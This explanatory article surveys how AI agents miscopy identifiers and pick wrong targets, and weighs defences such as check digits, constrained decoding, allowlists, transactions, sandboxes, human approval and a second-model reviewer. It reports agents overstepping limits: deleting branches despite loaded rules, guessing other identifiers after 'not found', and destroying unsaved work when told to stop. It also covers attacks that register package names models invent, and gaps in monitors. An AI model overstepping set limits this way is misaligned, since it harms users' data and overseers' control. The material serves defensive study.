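There is much less evidence for identifiers. In the clearest case, reported in *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, the model didn't replace one UUID with another. The miscopied UUID seems to end with characters from another of its own groups, which made it too long to be valid.

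When a model slips partway through copying a random identifier, the usual result may be the first part of one UUID joined to the last part of another, which matches no record. To name a different real record, the model has to pick the wrong UUID from the start. Identifiers that share a beginning lack this protection, because a slip in the last character can turn `acct_7H9j3` into `acct_7H9j2`, a different real account.

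Nobody appears to have measured how often complete swaps occur. *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* argues that when two similar identifiers are in view, the model's choice at each ambiguous token is close to a coin flip, but it does not measure this. Hale's totals don't give the rate of swaps either, because they combine misspelled identifiers with dropped ones and wrong item counts.

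An agent can choose the wrong record without misspelling anything, and the identifier it uses then nearly always belongs to something real. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's test of ambiguous requests, agents designed to act without first resolving the ambiguity used the right tool on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail test in which two customers matched the same lookup. Agents changed the wrong customer's account when the lookup returned that customer first. Sparse identifiers don't prevent these errors, because the agent copies a valid one.

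### What a check digit catches

Some identifiers include a digit whose only purpose is to expose errors. Credit card numbers, for example, mostly follow the Luhn rule, named after the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn. To check a number, software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number is valid if the total is a multiple of ten. For 10470920, the calculation is:

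| Digit | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 2 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The total for 10470920 is 30, so the number is valid. If a model swaps the second and third digits and writes 14070920, the total is 26 and the software rejects the number. If it writes 10470930, the total is 32 and the software rejects that number too.

The rule catches every single-digit error because doubling turns the ten digits into ten different values. Changing one digit therefore changes the total by between 1 and 9, so the new total can't be a multiple of ten. The rule also catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits except 09 and 90, because 0 and 9 count the same whether doubled or not. In the example, swapping 09 gives 10479020, which still adds up to 30.

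The rule misses other errors too. It accepts numbers in which two digits with one digit between them have changed places, such as 40170920. It also accepts numbers in which 22 has become 55, 33 has become 66 or 44 has become 77, or the reverse. When several digits are wrong at random, about one number in ten passes. This rate matters for language models because a single wrong token can change three digits at once, while Luhn designed the rule for people who type one digit at a time. Among stronger schemes, the Verhoeff algorithm also catches swaps between 09 and 90, and international bank account numbers use two check digits instead of one.

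If the last digit of an eight-digit account number is a Luhn check digit, only 10 million numbers are valid. Suppose half of these are in use. A one-digit error then never reaches a real account, and a number with several random errors reaches one about 5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no check digit and half of all possible numbers were in use.

But the rule can't detect a complete swap, because the other customer's number is also valid. It can't catch wrong amounts either, since they have no check digit. Some developers have adapted the idea for language models. Stubber's *Handlebars Helpers*, documentation for a tool used in AI workflows, describes random identifiers with a checksum character for lists that a model will refer back to. The checksum could expose blended or invented identifiers, but it wouldn't stop a model from choosing the wrong item on the list.

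### Invented package names

The most extensive data on how closely models' wrong strings resemble real ones is about software packages, which programmers install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes write code that uses packages that don't exist. These are not strictly copying errors, because the model usually recalls the name from training and has no correct string in its context to copy.

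In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. They then counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) did the same for Rust packages, leaving out cases where the model had mistaken part of a library for a package.

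| Edits needed to reach a real name | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% | 40.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | 13.5% |

Near-misspellings were a minority in both languages, but their share was much larger in Rust. Many of the Rust errors were systematic. In about a third of cases, the model left out a hyphen, as in `httpresponse` for `http-response`.

A small edit distance doesn't prove that the model misspelled the nearest name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and found 104 names that all five invented. Of these, 54 were one edit away from a registered package, and 81 were within two. Churilov considers the two-edit limit nearly meaningless because the registries are so crowded, with about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI. Crowding is less likely to explain the Rust result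 because, according to *Importing Phantoms* (2025), npm has nearly 20 times as many packages as Rust's registry.

*Importing Phantoms* also suggests that JavaScript's lower rate of invented names may be partly due to its crowded package registry, where an arbitrary name is more likely to exist. These studies count a made-up name as correct if it happens to belong to an unrelated package, so they miss the kind of error that reaches a real target.

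Newer models invent fewer package names, at least compared with the open models of 2024, which averaged 21.7%. Commercial models that year averaged 5.2%. The five models Churilov tested, one of them open, ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. Small models still do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, several of them small, invented about a quarter of the Python packages they named.

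An invented package name would normally fail safely, because the installer finds nothing to download. But an attacker can turn it into a real target, which nobody can do with a random UUID in a company's own database. The attacker asks a model programming questions, collects the package names it invents, and uploads a malicious package under one of them. The next time a model suggests that name and someone installs the package, the attacker's code runs. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the study costs about $1,160. Anyone with an email address can upload a package for free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.

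The attack depends on models repeating the package names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues asked 500 questions that had produced an invented name ten more times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker could therefore predict many of these errors. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who registered the invented name `huggingface-cli` for a harmless package. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated copying of the registry may account for some of them.

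Registries block some of these names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the names on an earlier version of the list open to registration. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, only 25 appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one contained malware, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

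## Whether restricting the model's output prevents wrong values

A check digit exposes some wrong account numbers after the model has written them. Software can also restrict the output during writing, because a model writes one token at a time and the program that runs it controls which tokens are available. This method, called constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break a given format or lead to a value outside a given list.

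Model providers now offer a standard setting that restricts the model's output. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises responses that always match the developer's schema, which specifies the fields a message must contain and the values each may hold. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* makes the same promise for tool calls.

### How software blocks a token

Suppose a refund tool's schema defines an account number as `acct_` followed by a digit, a capital letter, a digit, a lowercase letter and a digit, as in `acct_7H9j3`.

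1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that produces every well-formed call and nothing else.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it would without any restriction.
3. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows after the text so far and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100% and picks a token. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the call is complete.

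Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule for the scaling. For every allowed token,

**new probability = model's probability ÷ Z**

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all allowed tokens. In the invented example below, the model has written `acct_7H9j` and should write `3` next.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
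| `3` | 90% | 93.75% |
| `2` | 6% | 6.25% |
| a hyphen | 3% | 0% |
| a space | 1% | 0% |

Z is 96% here. A hyphen or a space would have made the number malformed, so the refund would have failed. Restricting the output moves most of their probability to the right digit but some to `2`, which slightly raises the chance of paying the wrong customer.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that blocking can't make the right answer less likely, provided that the schema allows that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because the software divides the probability of each allowed answer by a number no greater than 1. The same division applies to every wrong answer that the schema allows, so a restriction can make an agent more accurate and also a little more likely to reach a wrong target.

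Restricting a model's output guarantees only the form of a value. OpenAI warns in its guide that outputs "can still contain mistakes", and its `uuid` setting requires a value in UUID format but doesn't check that the UUID exists. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored form and content separately for five small models on 14 tasks. With constrained decoding, malformed output disappeared, but errors in content remained.

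*From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent running a GPT model in Codex that had to submit a bibliography. The identifier in its context was `cites_filtered_v3`, but it wrote `cset_filtered_61`. In the same call it correctly copied another identifier, `rev_cutoff_61`, which may be where the 61 came from. The test environment detected the mismatch and blocked the submission. A schema that only requires text would have accepted either string.

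Schemas can also limit numbers. OpenAI's version supports a maximum value and a maximum number of items in a list, so a developer can limit each call to 50 files. That limit would not have stopped the agent in the earlier example, which deleted 51 files in four batches of at most 15. If the correct payment is $1,250, a maximum of $2,000 would stop a payment of $4,250 but not one of $1,520.

### A fresh list of permitted values for each call

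A schema can also list the exact values a field may hold. If the software looks up the valid values before each call and puts them in the schema, the model can't write any other identifier.

Restricting the model's output helps most when the model would otherwise invent values. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) examined 72 tool calls in which the identifiers were unrestricted text, and found that the model had made up 43% of the identifiers. In one case, an agent was asked about defects at a factory's bonding station and used a plausible identifier that didn't exist. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent.

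In the deletion example, the list would contain the three paths that the user named. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, the only tokens allowed after `run-` are `104` and `107`, so the model can't begin `1407`. If the software builds the list from everything in `/data/atlas`, `run-1407` is permitted again.

The restriction also has to apply to the right field. Coding agents usually pass a whole shell command as one piece of text, and a schema for that field can't easily restrict only the path. The developer would need a separate deletion tool with a field for the path. Even then, a list of allowed paths only controls what the model writes, so later software could still change the call.

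OpenAI allows at most 1,000 listed values per schema. If a single field lists more than 250, those values can total at most 15,000 characters, which is enough for 416 UUIDs. A company with a million customers therefore has to narrow the list with a search first, and that search may leave out the right customer.

### Forced choices and the option to decline

If the right value is missing from the list, the model has to write a wrong one. Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the folder `old`, but the list contains only `old exports` and `run-1047`. Without the restriction, the model would write `old` with 90% probability, `run-1047` with 9.9% and `old exports` with 0.1%. These numbers are invented too.

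The software allows `old` as the first token because a permitted name begins with it. It then prevents the name from ending there, so the model can only continue with ` exports`. The agent archives the wrong folder, `old exports`, 90.1% of the time, although the model would almost never have chosen that name freely. If the model had been free to write `old`, the harness could have rejected the call, and someone would have noticed that the folder was missing from the list.

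*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this token-by-token blocking as myopic. A method that compared whole names would do no better here, because it would choose `run-1047` 99% of the time. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion depends on how much probability the model gave to valid continuations before the restriction was applied. When the right value is on the list, valid continuations usually have nearly all the probability and the restriction changes little, but when it is missing, the restriction can determine the whole answer.

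OpenAI's guide warns that the model can invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. The guide recommends telling the model to return empty values in such cases. A developer can also let a field hold either a listed value or `null`, which means no value. Adding `null` puts the right answer back among the allowed ones, in terms of Nguyen and colleagues' proof.

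OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal message that lets software detect when a model has refused an unsafe request. That message doesn't cover a missing account number, which isn't a safety matter, so the model still needs a permitted way to report it.

The option to ask the user helps only if the model uses it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models to act as office assistants. None of the trained versions learned to ask the user which contact was meant when a name was ambiguous. Training on refusals can also teach a model not to call tools. When the researchers included standard refusals from public data sets, one model's score on part of the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 88.0 to 31.4 for this reason. Removing them raised the score to 84.8.

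### Short labels in place of identifiers

Software can also hide the real identifier and give the model a handle, a short label such as item 3 that the software later translates back. For the deletion example, the harness would keep this table:

| Handle | Real path |
|---|---|
| 1 | `/data/atlas/run-1047` |
| 2 | `/data/atlas/run-1074` |
| 3 | `/data/atlas/old exports` |

The model outputs a request to delete items 1, 2 and 3. The harness looks up the paths and passes them directly to the function that deletes folders. The model can't misspell `run-1047` because it never writes the name, and there are no quotation marks for a shell to remove.

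Hale ran the most detailed public test of this method, published by Boundary, which makes a language for structured prompts. Claude Haiku received 200 items from 100 classes and had to list each class once, with its identifier, the names of its items and the number of items. Hale ran the test twice with UUIDs as identifiers, twice with integers, and twice with UUIDs that software replaced with integers before the request and restored afterwards.

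| Identifiers | Errors, run 1 | Errors, run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 | 48.5 |
| Integers | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| UUIDs replaced with integers | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The totals also include dropped identifiers and wrong counts, so most of the five to seven errors that remained with integers may be grouping and counting mistakes, which a shorter label wouldn't fix.

With 100 items in 50 classes, every method produced two to four errors. Hale also tried the stronger model Opus 4, which reached 100% accuracy with integers and 80% with UUIDs, but the post doesn't give the number of runs.

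Hale summarises the result as a drop in the error rate from about 50% to under 5%, but no single way of counting gives both figures. The averages are 48.5% and 5.5% when measured against the 100 classes, or 24% and 3% against the 200 items. The two UUID runs also differed by more than a factor of two. The test is good evidence that long lists of UUIDs led Haiku to make errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and the test includes no current model.

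As the previous section explained, a handle with a wrong digit usually refers to another real item. The table of handles can also go out of date. If the harness renumbers the folders after a new search, item 3 may refer to a different folder from the one the model read about. In *LLMs as Unreliable Narrators*, Verma avoids this by giving an item the same handle whenever it reappears, and recommends reminding the model of the active handles every few turns. Verma prefers handles for long conversations and lists of permitted values for single decisions.

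The lookup itself can contain errors, as Verma's sample code for permitted values shows. When two documents are both titled "Report", the code lists them as "Report" and "Report (2)". If the model chooses "Report (2)", the code searches for a document with that actual title and finds none. It then returns a message that the choice wasn't on the list and prompts the model to choose again. If the model now picks "Report", it gets the wrong document, although its first choice was right.

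### Values that pass from tool to tool

A model often needs an identifier only to hand it from one tool to the next. In that case it can write a short program that does this:

```
account = find_account(ticket="T-81")
refund(account=account.id, amount=40)
```

The first tool returns `acct_7H9j3`, and the program passes it to the second. The model writes the name `account.id` but never the account number.

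Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, gives copying as one reason for agents to call tools through code. When an agent attaches a meeting transcript to a customer's record the ordinary way, the model has to read the transcript and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. Anthropic warns that models may be more likely to make mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data between tool calls. It also describes a form of handle for private data, in which the harness replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model reads them and restores the real values when another tool needs them.

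The main example in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* is an agent that checks the travel expenses of 20 employees. The model writes a loop that gets each employee's identifier from one tool and passes it to another. In Anthropic's internal tests, running tools from a program raised accuracy from 25.6% to 28.5% on one set of tasks and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another. These figures measure whether the agent completed its tasks, so they don't show how many copying errors the method prevents.

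Kovalenko and Redchych get a similar effect without a full programming language. A later tool call can point to part of an earlier result, as in `$j.events[0].id`, meaning the identifier of the first event returned by call number *j*. The software fills in the real value. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) goes further and lets the model use names to operate on objects that stay in the running program.

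These methods remove the need to copy, but the model still has to refer to the right value. If a search returns two customers, a program that always takes the first may refund the wrong one. A loop can also repeat one wrong choice for hundreds of items. Some values don't appear in any earlier tool result, so the model has to type them, as it did with the amount, 40, and the ticket number in the program above.

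### Whether forced formats make models less accurate

Some researchers argue that a strict format distracts a model from its task. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) compared ordinary structured tool calls with a plain list in which the model wrote yes or no beside each tool. Across 10 models and 6,400 trials, accuracy was 69.1% with structured calls and 87.5% with the list.

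The result provides little evidence about exact values, because the tools in this test took no arguments. Besides using a different format, the plain-text version told the model to think first and required a decision on every tool.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format in the prompt separately from the effect of blocking tokens. They tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing. For the six open models, asking for a format alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with free text for six of the ten models on maths, science and logic.

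| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The figures for Claude and Grok with an enforced format cover only JSON, the data format that most tool calls use. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss came from other formats, such as XML, and it gained about 1.5 points with enforced JSON. So the more recent commercial models in this study lost little or nothing when made to use the format that matters most to agents.

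Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in October 2026 after testing eleven open models. When the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, constrained decoding matched or beat free output. Restricting the answer to plausible values, such as exactly four letters or a whole number from 0 to 999, improved results by up to 17.4%. The two papers may disagree partly because Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the reasoning is already finished, whereas in Lee and colleagues' main comparison the format also applied to the reasoning.

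Small models seem to do worst when they have to reason inside a strict format. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, letting a 1-billion-parameter model write a free draft before producing strict JSON raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 15.24% to 39.0%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can give a wrong answer in a valid format, which software will accept.

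The evidence favours letting an agent reason freely before it makes a restricted tool call. None of these studies tested how accurately a model copies an identifier into a restricted field. Copying takes little reasoning, so the restriction may reduce accuracy only slightly, but deciding which of several accounts the user meant can take a lot of reasoning.

### Guessing after "not found"

Looking up an identifier that matches nothing should fail safely, but the error message may lead the model to try another one. Pan's *The Hallucinated Tool Argument That Passed Schema Validation* describes an agent that looks up order `ORD-739241` and learns that it doesn't exist. The agent then tries `ORD-739242` and `ORD-739243`. Each guess has a valid format, and in the log the three lookups resemble a reasonable search.

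Pan's example is invented, but guesses like these would undo the protection that unused identifiers provide. If a random tenth of order numbers are in use, three guesses have a 27% chance of reaching at least one real order. If the company numbers its orders consecutively, the first guess may reach one.

It is unclear how often agents do this. *SilentProbe* (2026) found that after a search returned nothing, agents tried a different value in 11 of 94 cases, and none of the 11 found a result. They made the same kind of guess, but with related terms instead of identifiers, for instance changing "information security" to "cybersecurity".

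Repeated calls aren't always a bad sign. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times made up an answer in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. But those agents repeated the same call without changing an identifier. Woo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which up to 22.2% of trials contained three or more consecutive calls to the same tool, but that figure doesn't distinguish repeating a call from guessing a new identifier. They also note that some agent software retries failed calls automatically. Google's agent toolkit has a plugin that retries up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error.

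Retrying an action can do damage even when the value is right. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li that included episodes where the first attempt at an action that changes data was still pending or had arrived twice. Leading agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of those episodes. Repeating a payment this way would be a counting error, even if the amount was correct.

When an identifier matches no record, the safe response is to ask the user for another. In a session printed in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), a shop's agent looked up the address `thomas3019@example.com`, found no customer and asked for another address. The customer replied with `thomas3069@example.com`. The two addresses differ by one digit, so an agent that guessed similar addresses might have opened a real account, with no way of knowing whether it belonged to the customer.

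Pan recommends that the harness return a "not found" result with an instruction to ask the user instead of trying another identifier. The result could include similar identifiers from the company's data. These identifiers would all be real, so if the list isn't limited to the current customer's orders, it could lead the agent to another customer's order.

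## Whether checks outside the model catch the remaining errors

An agent with a restricted output can still write a valid but wrong value, such as a real folder that the user wanted to keep. Stopping this error requires a check outside the model. The table shows what the usual checks can do about each of the three causes.

| Check | Copying or counting error | Changed call | Wrong choice of target |
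|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved path compared with an allowlist | blocks paths that aren't listed | blocks them if the check comes after the change | blocks paths that aren't listed |
| Count of affected rows | catches it if the number of rows changes | same | same |
| Sandbox and narrow credentials | confine the damage to the permitted area | same | same |
| Dry run | shows the effect in advance | shows it if the dry run takes the same route | shows the effect in advance |
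| Approval by a person | works if the person spots the difference | works if the person sees what will run | works if the person knows the right target |
| Review by a second model | works if the second model has the right value in view | misses it if it reads only the first model's text | works if the choice clearly exceeds the request |
| Undo | reverses it if someone notices in time | same | same |

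### A deletion path, resolved and compared

Suppose the user permits deletions only inside `/data/atlas/run-1047`. That folder contains a link called `latest`, which points to `/data/atlas/run-1407`. The variable `RUN` holds the path of the permitted folder, and the agent writes

`rm -rf "$RUN/latest/cache"`

1. The shell replaces `$RUN`, which gives `/data/atlas/run-1047/latest/cache`. Judged by its text, this path lies inside the permitted folder.
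2. The check follows the path on the disk from left to right. `data`, `atlas` and `run-1047` are ordinary folders, but `latest` is a link. The check replaces everything up to that point with the link's destination, `/data/atlas/run-1407`.
3. `cache` is an ordinary folder, so the resolved path is `/data/atlas/run-1407/cache`.
4. The check splits both paths at the slashes and compares them part by part.

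| Part | Permitted folder | Resolved path | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `data` | `data` | yes |
| 2 | `atlas` | `atlas` | yes |
| 3 | `run-1047` | `run-1407` | no |

The harness refuses the deletion because the third part of the path doesn't match the permitted path. Because it compares whole parts, it also rejects a folder such as `/data/atlas/run-1047-final`, which begins with the same characters as the permitted path. It rejects a path cut short to `/data/atlas` because the third part is missing. If `RUN` is empty, the path becomes `/latest/cache`, and the harness rejects it because the first part doesn't match.

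The check would approve the right path on the wrong server unless the allowlist also names the machine. Another program could replace a folder between the check and the deletion, so the same program should resolve the path and delete the folder it found.

### Why the check has to see what will run

As the first section showed, a check on the model's text can approve `"/data/atlas/old exports"` before the command loses its quotation marks. The same check placed directly before `rm` finds `old`, which isn't on the list. Such changes happen in practice on Windows, where Yang and colleagues found a changed call in 65 of the 199 company sessions with at least one exposed call. The check therefore belongs just before the command runs, unless the harness refuses commands that it can't deliver intact.

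Rules that match the text of a command have another weakness, because a command can be reworded without changing its effect, and the same wording doesn't always have the same effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counted 52 in which such a filter contributed to the problem. People who approve commands have the same difficulty, since a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the disk.

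Wang and colleagues replicated an incident in which a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when software checked a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call.

### A database change that must affect exactly three rows

For a database, the harness can make the change provisionally and count its effects before making it permanent. Suppose a customer has three unpaid orders, and an agent has to cancel them:

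```
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE customer = 'acct_7H9j3' AND status = 'unpaid';
```

`BEGIN` opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still discard. After the update, the database reports how many rows it changed. If the number is three, the harness sends `COMMIT`, which makes the change permanent. Otherwise it sends `ROLLBACK`, which undoes the change.

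| What the agent's command did | Rows changed | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Used the right account number | 3 | commits |
| Used an account number that doesn't exist | 0 | rolls back |
| Left out the condition on the customer | 1,840 | rolls back |
| Used the number of a customer with one unpaid order | 1 | rolls back |
| Used the number of another customer with three unpaid orders | 3 | commits the wrong change |

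The last row is the weak point. It is a coincidence here, but many changes should affect exactly one row, such as a new email address for one customer, and any real account number then passes the check. If the command also requires the customer's surname to match, a number that belongs to someone else usually changes no rows. This works somewhat like a check digit, but it can also catch cases where one customer's whole number has been swapped for another's.

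The expected number of affected rows has to come from the user or from a separate query. If the model supplies it, a command based on a miscount can pass the check. The count the database reports can also be too low, because databases usually include only the rows the command itself changed, not linked rows deleted as a result.

*Cordon* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's actions in general. Its system keeps local changes reversible and holds back effects on the outside world until the whole group of actions has passed validation. The delay is necessary because a rollback can't undo outside effects such as a sent email.

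### Sandboxes, narrow credentials and dry runs

A sandbox or limited credentials can block an unsafe action even if nobody notices the error behind it. If the agent has no password for the production server, any deletion it attempts there fails, whatever led to the attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent can't use.

These limits are often too coarse to catch a wrong character. `run-1047` and `run-1407` sit in the same folder, so a sandbox that lets the agent work in `/data/atlas` lets it delete either one. Anthropic warns that an agent can still modify any project folder that its sandbox makes writable. The sandbox built into Claude Code's Bash tool covers only shell commands, and the built-in file tools run outside it. But a tight sandbox blocks legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found a badly fitting sandbox in 41 of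 their 290 reports, and describe how repeated offers to rerun a command without protection lead users to turn the sandbox off.

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. Terraform can list the resources it would destroy. In the DataTalks.Club case, this list should have included the production database, though someone would still have had to read it. A dry run is reliable only if the test command reaches the program by the same route as the real one and nothing relevant changes between the two runs.

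Many programs have no such mode. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, gets a similar result by running the real command but keeping its changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a build or a code formatter, also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, the agent received a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage itself in eight projects. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them.

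In these projects the damage came from hidden side effects. The test doesn't show whether an agent that had deleted `run-1407` would recognise the name in the list as its own mistake.

### How carefully people read approval requests

A person approving an agent's requests could catch errors from all three causes, provided that they read the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7% of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Only 31.8% said they check the file named in the request, where a wrong character would appear. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

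*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure is 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after accounting for how much they used agents. Only 20% log or audit what their agents do, so most would lack the record they need to tell a miscopied path from a changed command.

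Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

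Anthropic used the result to argue for its own automated reviewer, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But the commands were easier to recognise than two swapped digits in a folder name. In the invented example from the first section, 5 wrong values matched something real, and a reviewer who caught 13.6% of them would miss 4.3 on average.

An approval request might catch more errors if it showed the resolved target in terms the user recognises. "Delete `run-1407`, which is not one of the three folders you named" is hard to misread. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to their code are less likely to approve destructive commands without scrutiny. This suggests that concrete information helps, but none of these studies tested requests of this kind.

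### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a second model that decides whether each action fits what the user asked for. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People had caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have stopped few of them.

In an earlier test, Anthropic used 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The second model missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The model also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with ambiguous requests in which the share of missed actions was 81%.

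Neither test measured whether the reviewer catches wrong characters, but its design suggests which ones it could catch. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results so that hidden instructions in them can't influence it. It could catch the agent writing `run-1407` when the user typed `run-1047`, because it reads both strings. If the agent looked up `acct_7H9j3` with a tool and then wrote `acct_7H9j2`, the reviewer would see only the wrong identifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

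The reviewer is better placed to stop a doubtful choice by the agent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user never named that job. It can't be relied on to catch commands that the shell changes, because it judges each command before the shell processes it.

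### Undo, and what people did when their limits failed

The last resort is to reverse the damage, which often isn't possible. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the outcome was known, the harm was at least partly permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair, for example with Git, in 31%.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how far a user can reverse their actions. Its experiments with files and databases showed that recovery depends on what the software saved beforehand and what has changed since. For example, restoring yesterday's copy of a table also removes today's correct entries.

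*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public cases in which Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI crossed a limit that the user had relied on. Nobody reported noticing a problem before the action began. In 16 cases, people noticed only after damage had occurred. Their attempts to intervene contained the problem fully in 6 cases and partly in 8.

The controls rarely failed. In 17 cases the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, and Claude Code loaded them only when it opened a file with one tool. Claude Code edited a file through the shell instead and inserted an invisible character. The user found the corruption days later, and restoring a backup reintroduced the character because the backup contained it too. In five more cases, the user had treated a written instruction as if software enforced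 it.

Only three cases involved a control that failed outright, and two of these concern exact constraints. A Gemini CLI user had loaded 14 rules against dangerous commands, including deleting Git branches, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A Codex user had limited a scheduled task to 17 runs, but it ran 116 times by the user's count of the logs. That limit failed in the software around the model, so a model that counts perfectly would not have prevented the extra runs.

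Stopping the agent didn't always help. One user typed "STOP" during unwanted edits, and the agent reverted the files without checking for unsaved work, which is itself destructive. In another case, Codex displayed an error for a change that had gone through, and the retry duplicated the work. Several people had to work out which of two versions of their session was real before they could repair anything. Afterwards, some replaced written instructions with checks they could inspect, such as a program that examines every write before it happens.

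Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, so the counts don't show how common any of these failures is.

### Defences and warnings in replicated incidents

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of defences. They reran about half of their replicated incidents with protections taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. They group allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps as tool-layer checks. To test confirmation, they used a simulated user who approved only actions the task had asked for.

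| Model | Harm with tool-layer checks | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3 of 144 (2%) | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 of 154 (4%) | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 144 (5%) | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 144 (3%) | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
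| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 144 (3%) | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

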